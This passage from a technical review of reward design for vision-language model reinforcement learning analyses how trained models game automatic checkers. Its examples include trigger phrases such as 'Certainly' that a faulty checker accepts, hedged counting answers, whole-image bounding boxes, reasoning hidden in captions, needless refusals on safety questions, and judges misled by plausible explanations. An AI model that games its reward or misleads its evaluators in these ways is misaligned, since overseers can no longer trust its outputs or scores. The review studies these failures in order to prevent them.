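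γ · (r − ln r − 1), where r = P(response | question, image) / P(response | question, masked image).

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.2 with the masked image, r is 4 and the expression in brackets is about 1.6. If the probability is 0.8 in both cases, r is 1 and the expression is zero. Training therefore favours responses whose probability depends on the image. The weight γ is small (0.02 for the 3B model).

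| Model | All benchmarks, GRPO | All benchmarks, PAPO | Vision-dependent benchmarks, GRPO | Vision-dependent benchmarks, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.9% | 49.9% | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 61.7% | 54.1% | 59.4% |

PAPO improved every model's average score, with larger gains on the benchmarks that depend on vision. But at 7B, about 60% of the overall gain came from a single counting test, where the score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Without that test, the average rose by 1.3 points instead of 2.9. Wang and colleagues also report a relative gain of 17.5% over DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but the DAPO run had collapsed late in training. Their manual error analysis is more direct evidence, as it showed that PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5%.

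The added term measures dependence on the image, not accuracy. A model can depend on the image just as much when it misreads a number as when it reads it correctly, or when it recognises a dog and gives the usual number of legs. Only the ordinary reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The term also has no upper limit, so a model can raise it without reasoning better. With the term's weight, γ, at 0.04, the 3B model's average fell to 34.4%. Models that collapsed tended to write unrelated words in their reasoning. Penalising uncertain predictions, both with the full image and with the masked one, prevented the collapse at lower weights but not at 0.04.

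PAPO applies its term to every token, although many words in a solution would be the same whatever the picture showed. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions for each token when given the real image and when given an uninformative version of it. Only a small share of tokens depended strongly on the image, mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. Huang, Qu and colleagues' method updates the model only on the 40% of tokens that depend most on the image, and gives more weight to responses that depend more on the image overall. They report average accuracy 19.2% above the baseline for the 7B model and 7.6% above it for the 32B model. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) builds on a similar measure.

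*Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026) seems to contradict this approach. In that paper, training only on image-dependent tokens gave worse results than ordinary GRPO because the model no longer learned to reason coherently. The studies may have kept different shares of the tokens, and Huang and colleagues also reweight whole responses. These differences could explain part of the disagreement.

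The differences between these methods are modest. *CPPO* (2026), which applies a contrastive loss to perception tokens, reached 48.2% with a 7B model, compared with 46.8% for PAPO with the same data and number of steps. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) measures perception separately from problem solving by asking models what geometry diagrams show. Its method, MSPO, gave 7,084 correct responses, 175 more than PAPO.

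Another approach rewards the model for changing its answer when the evidence changes. *DeFacto* (2025) rewards the model for answering "Unknown" when the relevant part of the image is masked. It penalises any other answer, and penalises the correct answer most, because the model has given it without the evidence. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs each video with an altered one. If a share p of responses to the original are correct and a share q of responses to the altered video are as expected, the average bonus is λpq, where λ sets its size. A model that ignores the video may have a high p, but when the alteration should change the answer, its q and its bonus are close to zero.

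Penalising correct answers given without the evidence makes sense only if the question requires that evidence. When the text contains everything needed, as in the right triangle problem, *DeFacto* would apply its largest penalty to sound reasoning. A developer would have to remove such questions first, or apply the penalty only where the text alone doesn't determine the answer.

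## Choosing automatic rewards that are hard to game

Automatic rewards rely on a program or another model to check each response, and every such checker makes mistakes. The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether the model being trained can learn to cause it.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers at random. Every wrong answer has the same chance of a reward, so the model gains nothing by being wrong in a different way. Suppose another checker accepts every wrong answer that contains the phrase "as the image clearly shows", and no other wrong answers. If the phrase initially appears in 1% of wrong answers, this checker starts out making a tenth as many errors. But once the model writes the phrase in every response, the reward no longer depends on correctness.

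In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on language models learning sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors mostly slowed training, and so did a checker that wrongly rejected some kinds of correct answer. When the checker rejected everything written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

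Wrongly accepting answers did more lasting harm. *Checking the Checkers* gives the final accuracy as 64.3% when the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly" and 0.6% when it accepted any containing "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. Responses that opened with "Certainly" still contained mostly sound arithmetic, whereas "python" led the model to write code and invent its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference as

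C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain trigger t,

where the true advantage comes from a perfect checker. Common triggers with a negative C led to collapse. Those with a positive C tended to leave accuracy stuck below its potential, because the faulty checker soon accepted nearly every response and gave no further training signal.

The error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how well training will go. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true answer. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, probably because the reward pushed the answers consistently in one direction. J, the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses, has the same weakness if a developer measures it only once.

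Vision-language models have learned to exploit similar loopholes. The technical report *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a pilot run in which, after more than 500 training iterations, the model learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which some of the models used as judges accepted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were meant to draw a box around an object but instead drew it around the whole image or a single pixel, whichever the scoring rule favoured.

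### Three rewards for safety questions

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how it varies with the reward and model size, using Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They gave each model supervised fine-tuning on 2,439 examples, then trained it with GRPO on 649 questions (415 harmless and 234 risky). Another version of the training set added ambiguous questions.

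The first reward, which they call "outcome-only", depends on the question's risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase. It ignores what an answer says. The second, "answer-aware" reward gives these choices less weight and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference response:

word score = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response).

| Question and response | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward, before the word score |
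|---|---|---|
| Risky, refuses | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Risky, answers | −3.0 | −1.25 |
| Harmless, refuses | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Harmless, answers | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous, refuses | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Ambiguous, answers | +0.5 | +0.25 |

The outcome-only reward favours refusing whenever the model is unsure. If a question is risky with probability q and otherwise harmless, refusing earns 3q − 1.5(1 − q) on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing is better when q is above one third. Since 36% of the training questions were risky, a model that ignored both the image and the question would earn slightly more by always refusing than by always answering.

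Without the word score, the answer-aware reward would raise this threshold only slightly, to about 36%. The word score causes most of the change because a refusal shares few words with a helpful reference answer. But it does not measure whether an answer is right. If the reference is "The sign says stop", the response "The sign says yield" contains three of the four words and earns 2.6 of the 3 points.

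The third reward adds a check for visual evidence. For the safety questions, a larger model listed what each image showed, in about 19 phrases on average. A response earned up to 0.75 points for mentioning items on the list and lost points for words found in neither the list nor the reference. For a second task, answering questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced this keyword check with a model judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, which received the image and rated whether the response's main claims matched it.

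### Measuring failures that training rewards

The same 235-billion-parameter model also assessed the trained models, as the "oracle". It received the image, the question, the risk label and the reference response. Yao and colleagues calculated four measures from its verdicts and scores. Below, r is the training reward, s is the oracle's score from 0 to 10, "before" is the fine-tuned model, and "after" is the same model after reinforcement learning.

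- Hacking rate = P(the oracle labels the new response as hacking). The label covers unnecessary refusals, generic answers and responses that look safe but don't help.
- Newly rewarded failure rate = P(hacking, given that r_after > r_before).
- Reward-oracle gap = average of (s_after − s_before). Despite its name, this is simply the change in the oracle's score, so a negative value means that responses got worse.
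- Worse rate = P(s_after < s_before).

To illustrate the second measure, suppose the oracle labels 30 of 100 new responses as hacking. The training reward rose on 40 of the questions, and 24 of the new responses to those questions are hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is therefore 60%, compared with 30% overall, and only six of the responses to the other 60 questions are hacking. If the original responses to the 24 questions were sound, training replaced them with failures that received higher rewards.

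However, the measure does not account for whether the original responses were already failures. All three rewards for the safety questions deduct 0.01 points per word, so shortening a needless refusal from 30 words to 10 raises its reward by 0.2 points. If all 24 original responses were already needless refusals and training only shortened them, the newly rewarded failure rate would still be 60%. A developer can rule this out by having the oracle label the original responses too.

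Yao and colleagues found that the newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the hacking rate for both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, at 2 and 32 billion parameters. They conclude that training created failures. The drop in oracle scores under the outcome-only reward is more direct evidence of this, because those scores compare each response with the original one.

### Better rewards and larger models

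The table shows results on 320 test questions without ambiguous cases. The last two columns are for the answer-aware reward.

| Model size | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Hacking rate, keyword check added | Worse rate | Reward-oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
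| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, and the answer-aware reward reduced hacking at every size. But with the outcome-only reward, even at 32B, 54.9% of responses scored lower than before training. The average score fell by 0.64 points at 32B, compared with 0.98 points at 2B.

Since only 18.3% of the 32B responses counted as hacking, at least a third of all responses got worse in some other way. The length deduction may be one reason. A 100-word answer to a harmless question loses a full point, two thirds of what the outcome-only reward gives for answering, so the model could get a higher reward by writing shorter answers. The worse rate also counts even tiny drops in the oracle's score. Comparing two responses from the same fine-tuned model would show how much of this rate is ordinary variation.

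Ambiguous questions made hacking more common. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. That reward gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous question than for answering it, whereas the reference responses answer and add a brief safety note. The reward therefore trained the model to do what the oracle would mark as a failure. However, the rate also rose with the answer-aware reward, from 25.5% to 30.6%, even though that reward favours answering. Some of the increase may come from harder test questions.

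The oracle and the trained models are all Qwen models, and another Qwen model wrote the risk labels and references. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the hacking rates may reflect the oracle's biases. People could check a sample of the oracle's verdicts, particularly on refusals, where the definition of hacking leaves room for judgement.

### Keyword checks and model judges

Adding the keyword check raised the hacking rate at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Each difference is small for 320 questions, since a single rate has a standard error of about 2 to 3 percentage points. But the direction was consistent, and with ambiguous questions the gap at 2B was 6.1 percentage points. The rate probably rose because a model can earn the evidence points by naming objects in the picture, whether or not they help answer the question. The check also penalises correct descriptions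 that use words missing from the list.

On the chart questions, the model judge lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the checker. The same model rewarded the responses during training and assessed them afterwards, so the lower rate may partly reflect responses that suit that judge. A fairer test would use both checkers on both tasks and have people or an unrelated model assess the responses afterwards.

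Model judges can also be gamed. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) tested 14 judges on an image, a question and a proposed answer, with no reference answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers presented alone, 29.7% of those with a short justification, and 28.6% of those with a chain of thought. Adding explanations also reduced the share of correct answers they rejected, from 23.3% to about 12%, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that the judges had become more lenient.

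The effect was largest in open models, which developers are more likely to run as judges during training. Qwen3-VL-32B rejected 43.8% of wrong answers when they were shown alone and 18.8% when they came with a chain of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations. The questions were hard for most of the judges, which answered 52.1% correctly on average, so they may make fewer mistakes on easier questions. Cai and colleagues did not train a model against these judges, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the explanation as well as the answer, so it could learn which explanations judges approve.

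Judges may also make little use of the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could identify which of two answers people had preferred. GPT-4o matched people's choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. It was 59 points more accurate when people preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the less informative one. Making the answers equally long reduced this gap only to about 45 points, so length was not the main cause. The researchers propose that the judge first correct both answers against the image and then compare each with the corrected version, which raised judging performance by up to 9.8%.

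Where questions have exact answers, a rule-based check is harder to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checks accept are correct, but that they also reject 7 to 14% of correct answers. One remedy is to consult a small model only when the rule rejects an answer, which raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and training time by 6%. The model then reviews mainly wrong answers, so its tendency to accept them matters even more. Rules also have to suit the task. The GLM developers note that "43" and "43.0" are equal in mathematics but not when a model transcribes text from an image, and they recommend testing each domain's checker on typical responses before training.

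### How the training algorithm responds

Yao and colleagues also compared three training algorithms under a deliberately bad reward. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and all other responses lost 1. GRPO's hacking rate was 48 to 53% across model sizes. RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the other responses in its group, had a rate of 67 to 68%. The rate for DAPO, the GRPO variant, fell from 67.2% with the 2B model to 45.5% with the 8B model.

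GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of this. If one response in a group of eight earns 5 and the others −1, its advantage is 6 under the usual form of RLOO but about 2.65 under GRPO, and it would still be 2.65 if the reward were 50. But GRPO also learned the bad reward most slowly, so its benefit might shrink with longer training, and learning slowly could be a drawback when the reward is good. Fixing the reward seems a better use of effort than choosing an algorithm that resists a bad one.

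### Text-only shortcuts in learned reward models

Instead of prompting a general model to judge, a developer can train a reward model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The reward model gives each response a score r, and training lowers

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse),

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. As in supervised fine-tuning, the model can lower this loss without using the image, provided the wording alone shows which response is better.

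In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from InternVL2-8B, each on one of three datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V had rated the responses. In POVID, the worse responses were good ones with invented details added, and in RLHF-V, people had corrected the errors in model responses. Average accuracy was 91.4% on test pairs from the training dataset but 68.1% on pairs from the other two. When the models were trained and tested without images, average accuracy on pairs from their own dataset fell by only 1.2 points.

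In POVID, for example, the added details often have nothing to do with the question, so a reward model can learn to penalize irrelevant description whether or not it is true. The POVID reward model scored 100% on its own test pairs but 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. More data of the same kind made little difference. With VLFeedback, increasing the training set from 3,000 to 79,000 instructions raised accuracy on the other datasets only from 78.8% to 79.3%.

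To reduce the reliance on text, Li and colleagues train a text-only twin alongside the main reward model. They multiply the main model's loss on each pair by

weight = L_text / (L_text + L_main),

where L_text and L_main are the two models' losses on that pair. If the main loss is 0.3 and the twin finds the pair easy, with a loss of 0.1, the weight is 0.25. If the twin fails, with a loss of 1.2, the weight is 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the text does not settle. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the other datasets.

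Li and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses to each question, and GPT-4o graded the choices. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Choosing with the ordinary RLHF-V reward model lowered the score to 39.9, while choosing with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. Using a reward model that relies on text shortcuts can therefore be worse than using none. But choosing among 64 responses is less likely to expose a reward model's weaknesses than reinforcement learning is, so the reweighted version could still be exploitable. The method may also give extra weight to pairs with wrong labels, since the twin will often fail on those too.

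*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses no human preferences. It trains a small scoring layer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL model to rate a web caption above an altered version of it. Both captions describe the same image, so the scoring layer cannot tell them apart from the image alone. The alterations might still leave cues in the wording, as POVID's added details did, and a text-only twin would be a good test for them. The researchers then retrained the scoring layer on captions from the model they wanted to improve, with labels from an automatic checker. The new version reduced invented details in captions but scored lower on every reward-model benchmark, which suggests that these benchmarks are a weak basis for choosing a reward.

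### Checking the reward during training

A checker that works well before training can fail later, as the model's responses change. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small checker, fine-tuned for mathematics, that was accurate on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's judgments of the same responses, and the trained model's accuracy later collapsed. A developer can detect this problem by regularly having a stronger checker or people score a sample of new responses, and plotting those scores alongside the original checker's.

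Using a trusted checker for some of the training steps can also limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth step, models that would otherwise have stalled mostly recovered. They had to use it at every second step to prevent collapse, and the models usually still kept producing the trigger.

Penalties for ignoring the image need the same scrutiny. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* tests one on Qwen3-VL-8B. The program shuffles the frames of each video and deducts λ points if the model's answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling. A correct answer in the right format normally earns 1 point, and a wrong one earns 0.1. With λ = 1, a correct answer that doesn't change after shuffling earns 0, so the model earns more by answering wrongly.

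| Penalty λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy | Correct and changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 17% |

Accuracy fell by 27 points, while the share of answers that were both correct and sensitive to frame order rose by 13. The paper interprets the lost accuracy as correct guesses the model had made without using the video, which may be partly right. But a single frame can be enough to answer some questions, and on those the penalty discourages correct answers that do use the video.

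Reliance on the shortcut rose sharply between about steps 16 and 24. Training for fifty steps with λ = 1 brought the share of unchanged answers down to 60% when it began before this rise, but left it at 78 to 88% when it began after the shortcut was established. A shortcut found only at the final evaluation may therefore be much harder to remove.

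## Making the model describe the image before it reasons

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from invented reasoning, as Wang and colleagues also note. Penalising answers that don't depend on the image can lower accuracy. A milder remedy is to have the model describe the image before it reasons, and to reward the description separately.

Developers first taught models this format by having them imitate examples. LLaVA-CoT is Llama 3.2 11B trained on captions and reasoning from GPT-4o. In a comparison by Xia and colleagues, it scored 54.8% on MathVista and 57.6% on MMStar, while the original Llama model scored 51.5% and 49.8%. Some of the gain must come from the new training examples rather than the format. LLaVA-CoT also did worse than Llama 3.2 on images of birds with misleading backgrounds. In HoneyBee, adding a caption before each solution raised average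 accuracy by 1.3 points.

Imitation is a weak way to teach accurate description. One wrong bar height in a chart caption is a single unlikely token among perhaps a hundred, so it hardly affects the loss. The later template in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) also calls for a transcription of all the text in the image, but the template alone does not make the transcription correct.

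### How Visionary-R1 rewards a caption

Xia and colleagues dropped the imitation stage. For their model, Visionary-R1, they combined 11 public datasets into 272,600 question-answer pairs, with no example reasoning and no filtering, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on them with GRPO. For each question, the model writes eight responses, each with a detailed caption, then reasoning, then an answer, in separate tags. The reward is

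R = accuracy + format + 0.1 × caption,

where each term is either 0 or 1. The caption earns its credit if the language part of the same model can answer the question from it without the image.

A caption could pass this test by stating the answer. The prompt therefore tells the language model to first check the caption for answers, explanations or reasoning. If it finds any, it must reply "Hacking Sample" instead of answering the question, and the caption gets no reward.

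This filter does not help when a model can guess the answer from the question alone. One of Xia and colleagues' examples asks for the top predator in a food web, with the options birds, crayfish, fish and none of these. A language model could probably choose "birds" whatever the caption described, so almost any caption would earn the credit.

### Why the caption reward works on easy questions

If all eight responses to an easy question are correct and in the right format, plain GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero. A response with a careless description and two words of reasoning is then as good as any other. The caption reward changes this. Suppose four of the eight captions contain enough information to answer the question. Those four responses earn 2.1 and the other four earn 2.0, so the mean is 2.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The advantages are

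(2.1 − 2.05) / 0.05 = +1 and (2.0 − 2.05) / 0.05 = −1.

With any other positive weight w in place of 0.1, the rewards are 2 + w and 2, the mean is 2 + w/2 and the standard deviation is w/2, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. More generally, if a share c of the captions pass, the responses with passing captions have an advantage of √((1 − c)/c) and the rest have −√(c/(1 − c)), whatever the weight.

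The weight does matter when some answers are wrong. Suppose half the answers are correct, and half the captions pass among both the correct and the wrong responses. The standard deviation is now about 0.50, so a passing caption raises a response's advantage by only 0.1/0.50, or about 0.2, while a correct answer raises it by about 2. A passing caption made a difference of 2 on the easy question, so the caption reward has about ten times as much effect there, where the accuracy reward provides no training signal.

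Dividing by such a small standard deviation also magnifies errors in the caption check. If seven captions pass and the eighth fails only because the language model made an arithmetic mistake, the eighth response gets an advantage of −2.65. Training then makes that whole response less likely, including its good caption.

### What the format and the reward each added

To separate the two parts, Xia and colleagues trained smaller versions, each on a single dataset. They used ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, for the two mathematics benchmarks, and A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, for the other two.

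| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with caption format | GRPO with caption format and caption reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.5% | 59.0% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| MathVision | 19.1% | 18.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| MMStar | 52.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| MMBench | 82.1% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 87.6% |

The format alone raised scores by 2.7 to 6.2 points over plain GRPO, and the caption reward added another 1.8 to 2.5. MathVista has 1,000 questions, so a single score on it has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but both changes raised scores on all four benchmarks.

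One example shows what the caption reward may contribute. The task was to count the shipments with exactly 56 boxes, using a stem-and-leaf plot of boxes per shipment. The GRPO model answered 1. With the caption format, the model explained how to read such a plot and correctly answered 0. With the caption reward, it also listed all 11 values before reasoning about them.

Training on the full dataset raised Visionary-R1's MathVista accuracy to 69.4%, compared with 61.8% for plain GRPO. On MMBench, plain GRPO lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 78.6%, a drop of 3.5 points, although the paper's discussion gives it as 1.5. Visionary-R1 scored 84.1% on MMBench after training on all 11 datasets but 87.6% after training on A-OKVQA alone, so the additional data did not help on every test.

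Xia and colleagues argue that captions keep the model from ignoring the image, but they don't report training or testing it without images. Their evidence is benchmark scores and examples. In other experiments, training with blank images produced half or more of the usual gain, so it would be important to compare Visionary-R1 with a version trained on blank images. That version would have to invent its captions, and it could then earn the caption reward only by guessing correctly or on questions it could answer from the text alone.

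### When the reasoning moved into the caption

The results also depended on the penalty for drifting away from the original model. Xia and colleagues compared several settings of its coefficient, again training on ChartQA:

| Method | Penalty coefficient | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visionary-R1 | Fixed at 0.04 | 60.9% | 19.3% |
| Visionary-R1 | Fixed at 0.008 | 60.7% | 18.7% |
| Visionary-R1 | Linear decay | 63.4% | 22.4% |
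| Visionary-R1 | Cosine decay from 0.04 to 0 | 64.6% | 22.7% |
| GRPO | Fixed at 0.04 | 59.0% | 18.2% |
| GRPO | Cosine decay from 0.04 to 0 | 59.6% | 18.4% |

With the coefficient fixed at 0.008, the model learned to write a short chain of reasoning in the caption section and leave the reasoning section empty. With the coefficient at 0.04, responses became extremely long and meaningless around step 700, and both the format and caption rewards fell sharply. Both runs ended slightly below the untrained model's 61.5%.

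The "Hacking Sample" filter should have caught reasoning in the caption, but a response that fails it loses only 0.1 points, while a correct answer earns a full point. Once all eight responses to a question put reasoning in the caption, they all lose the same 0.1 and the penalty cancels out. The filter can therefore discourage this only while some responses still contain a real caption.

Cosine decay lowers the coefficient slowly at first, then keeps it below 0.008 for about the last 30% of training. The model did not return to the shortcut then, which suggests that its way of using the caption is set early in training. The schedule alone did little for plain GRPO. Visionary-R1 leads plain GRPO by 5.0 points on MathVista when both use the schedule, but by only 1.9 when the coefficient is fixed at 0.04.

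### Rewarding descriptions that the model can reason from

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar check but keeps its reward separate. The model first receives the image and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. In a second pass, it receives only the question and its own description, and earns a second reward if it answers correctly. Training converts the two rewards into advantages separately, so the description reward does not become weaker when the answers in a group differ. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the second pass increased the time for 20 training steps from 10.5 to 13 hours.

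The team trained three models on about 47,000 questions and averaged their scores over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Answer reward only | With description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

For the two Qwen models, ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, some of which may come from better answer formatting. The untrained 3B model scored only 27.1% on HallusionBench, far below chance for yes-or-no questions, but 66.0% in the HoneyBee tests. Formatting problems may also have lowered Visionary-R1's scores in Li and colleagues' test, where it scored 26.7% on HallusionBench and averaged 33.9%, less than the untrained model. Its low average is therefore weak evidence against the caption format.

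To test whether the description reward reduced shortcuts, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each question from the model's description alone. The language shortcut rate is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly but Gemini cannot answer correctly from the description. The paper's printed averages do not match its individual scores. Recalculated from those scores, the average rate for the 3B model is 8.4% with the description reward and 9.1% without it, and for the 7B model it is 8.7% either way.

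The rate is also an imperfect measure of shortcuts, because a model may read a complicated diagram correctly, describe it incompletely and still answer from what it saw. The team's comparison on ViLP, a benchmark in which some images contradict what the text suggests, is a more direct measure. The description reward raised the 7B Qwen model's accuracy there from 51.3% to 52.6%.

Some of the gain may be unrelated to vision. According to the published equations, the second reward updates the tokens of the second pass, in which the model reasons from text, so it may train the model more to use descriptions than to write them. That would fit the 7B model's results on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of knowledge and reasoning, where the description reward raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.1%.

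The second-pass prompt does not tell the model to reject descriptions that contain the answer, so a description could earn the reward by stating it. The team does not report how often this happened.

### Separating the observer from the solver

Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, make the description a separate response. Their method, PRCO, prompts one model to play two roles. As the "Observer", it receives the image and the question and writes four captions of the evidence that matters for the question. As the "Solver", it answers the question eight times from each caption. A caption's reward is

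(1 − leak) × share of the Solver's answers that are correct,

where leak is 1 if another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, finds that the caption gives away the answer, and 0 otherwise. A caption that leads to six correct answers out of eight earns 0.75. One that states the answer earns nothing, even if all eight answers are correct.

The Solver does not receive the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps. After that, it receives both the image and the caption. Miao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 39,000 ViRL questions, tested several variants, and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks.

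| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.5% |
| GRPO | 45.5% |
| DAPO | 47.4% |
| PRCO | 49.6% |
| PRCO without the leak check | 48.7% |
| PRCO with captions scored by a fixed copy of the original model | 48.2% |
| PRCO without training on the captions | 48.2% |
| PRCO with the image always withheld from the Solver | 47.7% |
| PRCO with the image given to the Solver from the start | 47.2% |
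| PRCO without training on the answers | 44.5% |

PRCO borrows several training techniques from DAPO, so DAPO is the fairest baseline. PRCO improves on it by 2.2 points for the 7B model and 1.3 for the 3B model. Training on the answers was much more important than training on the captions, which added only 1.4 points.

The Solver had to receive the image neither too early nor too late. If it had the image from the start, it could solve the problem without reading the caption, so good and bad captions earned similar rewards and the Observer had little to learn from. If it never received the image, it lacked any information the caption left out.

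The leak check raised the average by almost a point, but about four fifths of that gain came from one benchmark, WeMath. On MathVerse and LogicVista, the version without the check did slightly better. Miao and colleagues report that the Observer was more likely to put the answer in the caption without the check. That fits the lower average, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

They also examined whether the rewarded captions were good descriptions. GPT-5.5 rated captions for 200 training questions, and when it preferred one of two captions, that caption also had the higher reward 73.5% of the time. For wrong answers on WeMath, GPT-5.1 attributed 39.2% fewer to misreading the picture after PRCO than before training, compared with 7.6% fewer after GRPO. This is better evidence of improved perception than average accuracy is, although it depends on GPT-5.1's judgement of what caused each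 error.

Another way to prevent leaks is to make a single caption serve several questions. In *CapRL++* (2026), a language model that sees only the caption answers multiple-choice questions about the image, and its accuracy is the reward. A caption that just states one answer would not help with the other questions. According to the paper, a judge's overall rating of a caption is easier to exploit, because judges may favour long or short captions regardless of content.

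### Rewarding facts read from the image

A useful caption may still contain mistakes, because the Solver needs only some of its details. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewards individual facts. Xiao, Xu and colleagues first used 50 MathVista questions to test how ordinary GRPO training on geometry problems affected perception. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reading of the image changed between right and wrong on only six questions, four in one direction and two in the other, which could easily be chance. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which reinforcement learning on reasoning improved a model's mathematics but lowered its score on outlining objects in images.

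To obtain the facts, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the training problems from Geometry3K and kept the 1,442 solutions with correct answers. A language model then extracted the visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10". A manual check found that 96% of the facts were correct. During training, another language model judges which of these facts appear in a response, and the perception reward is

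facts that appear in the response / facts on the list.

The model can state the facts anywhere in its response, so this method needs no separate caption. The reward made responses more repetitive, so the team added a penalty for repeated phrases. The averages below are calculated from the published scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
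| Supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's solutions | 44.1% |
| GRPO | 50.6% |
| GRPO with repetition penalty | 51.7% |
| GRPO with perception reward | 51.6% |
| GRPO with both | 53.0% |
| A 32B vision-language model as judge, instead of a list of facts | 51.0% |

The full method gained 2.4 points over GRPO, but the repetition penalty alone gained about one point. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on the 50 MathVista questions, the trained model's perception differed from the original model's on 12 of them, ten in one direction and two in the other. A split this uneven is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.04), but the sample is small.

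Changing the weight of the perception reward from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO normalises rewards when responses differ only in the perception reward. The calculation for easy questions shows the same effect.

The quality of the judge mattered much more. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the reward rose quickly and levelled off early, while accuracy fell below the untrained model's on MathVerse (46.1% against 47.4%) and MathVision (24.2% against 25.1%). Xiao and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. The formula may also make this easier because it rewards listed facts but does not penalise false statements.

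Independent tests of the released models found smaller advantages. At 7B, Miao and colleagues measured 45.5% for Perception-R1, 44.9% for Vision-SR1 and 45.5% for their own GRPO model. At 3B, Vision-SR1 scored 38.8% and GRPO 38.0%. The models were trained on different data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the rewards, but they suggest that choosing a good training set can matter as much as adding a description reward.

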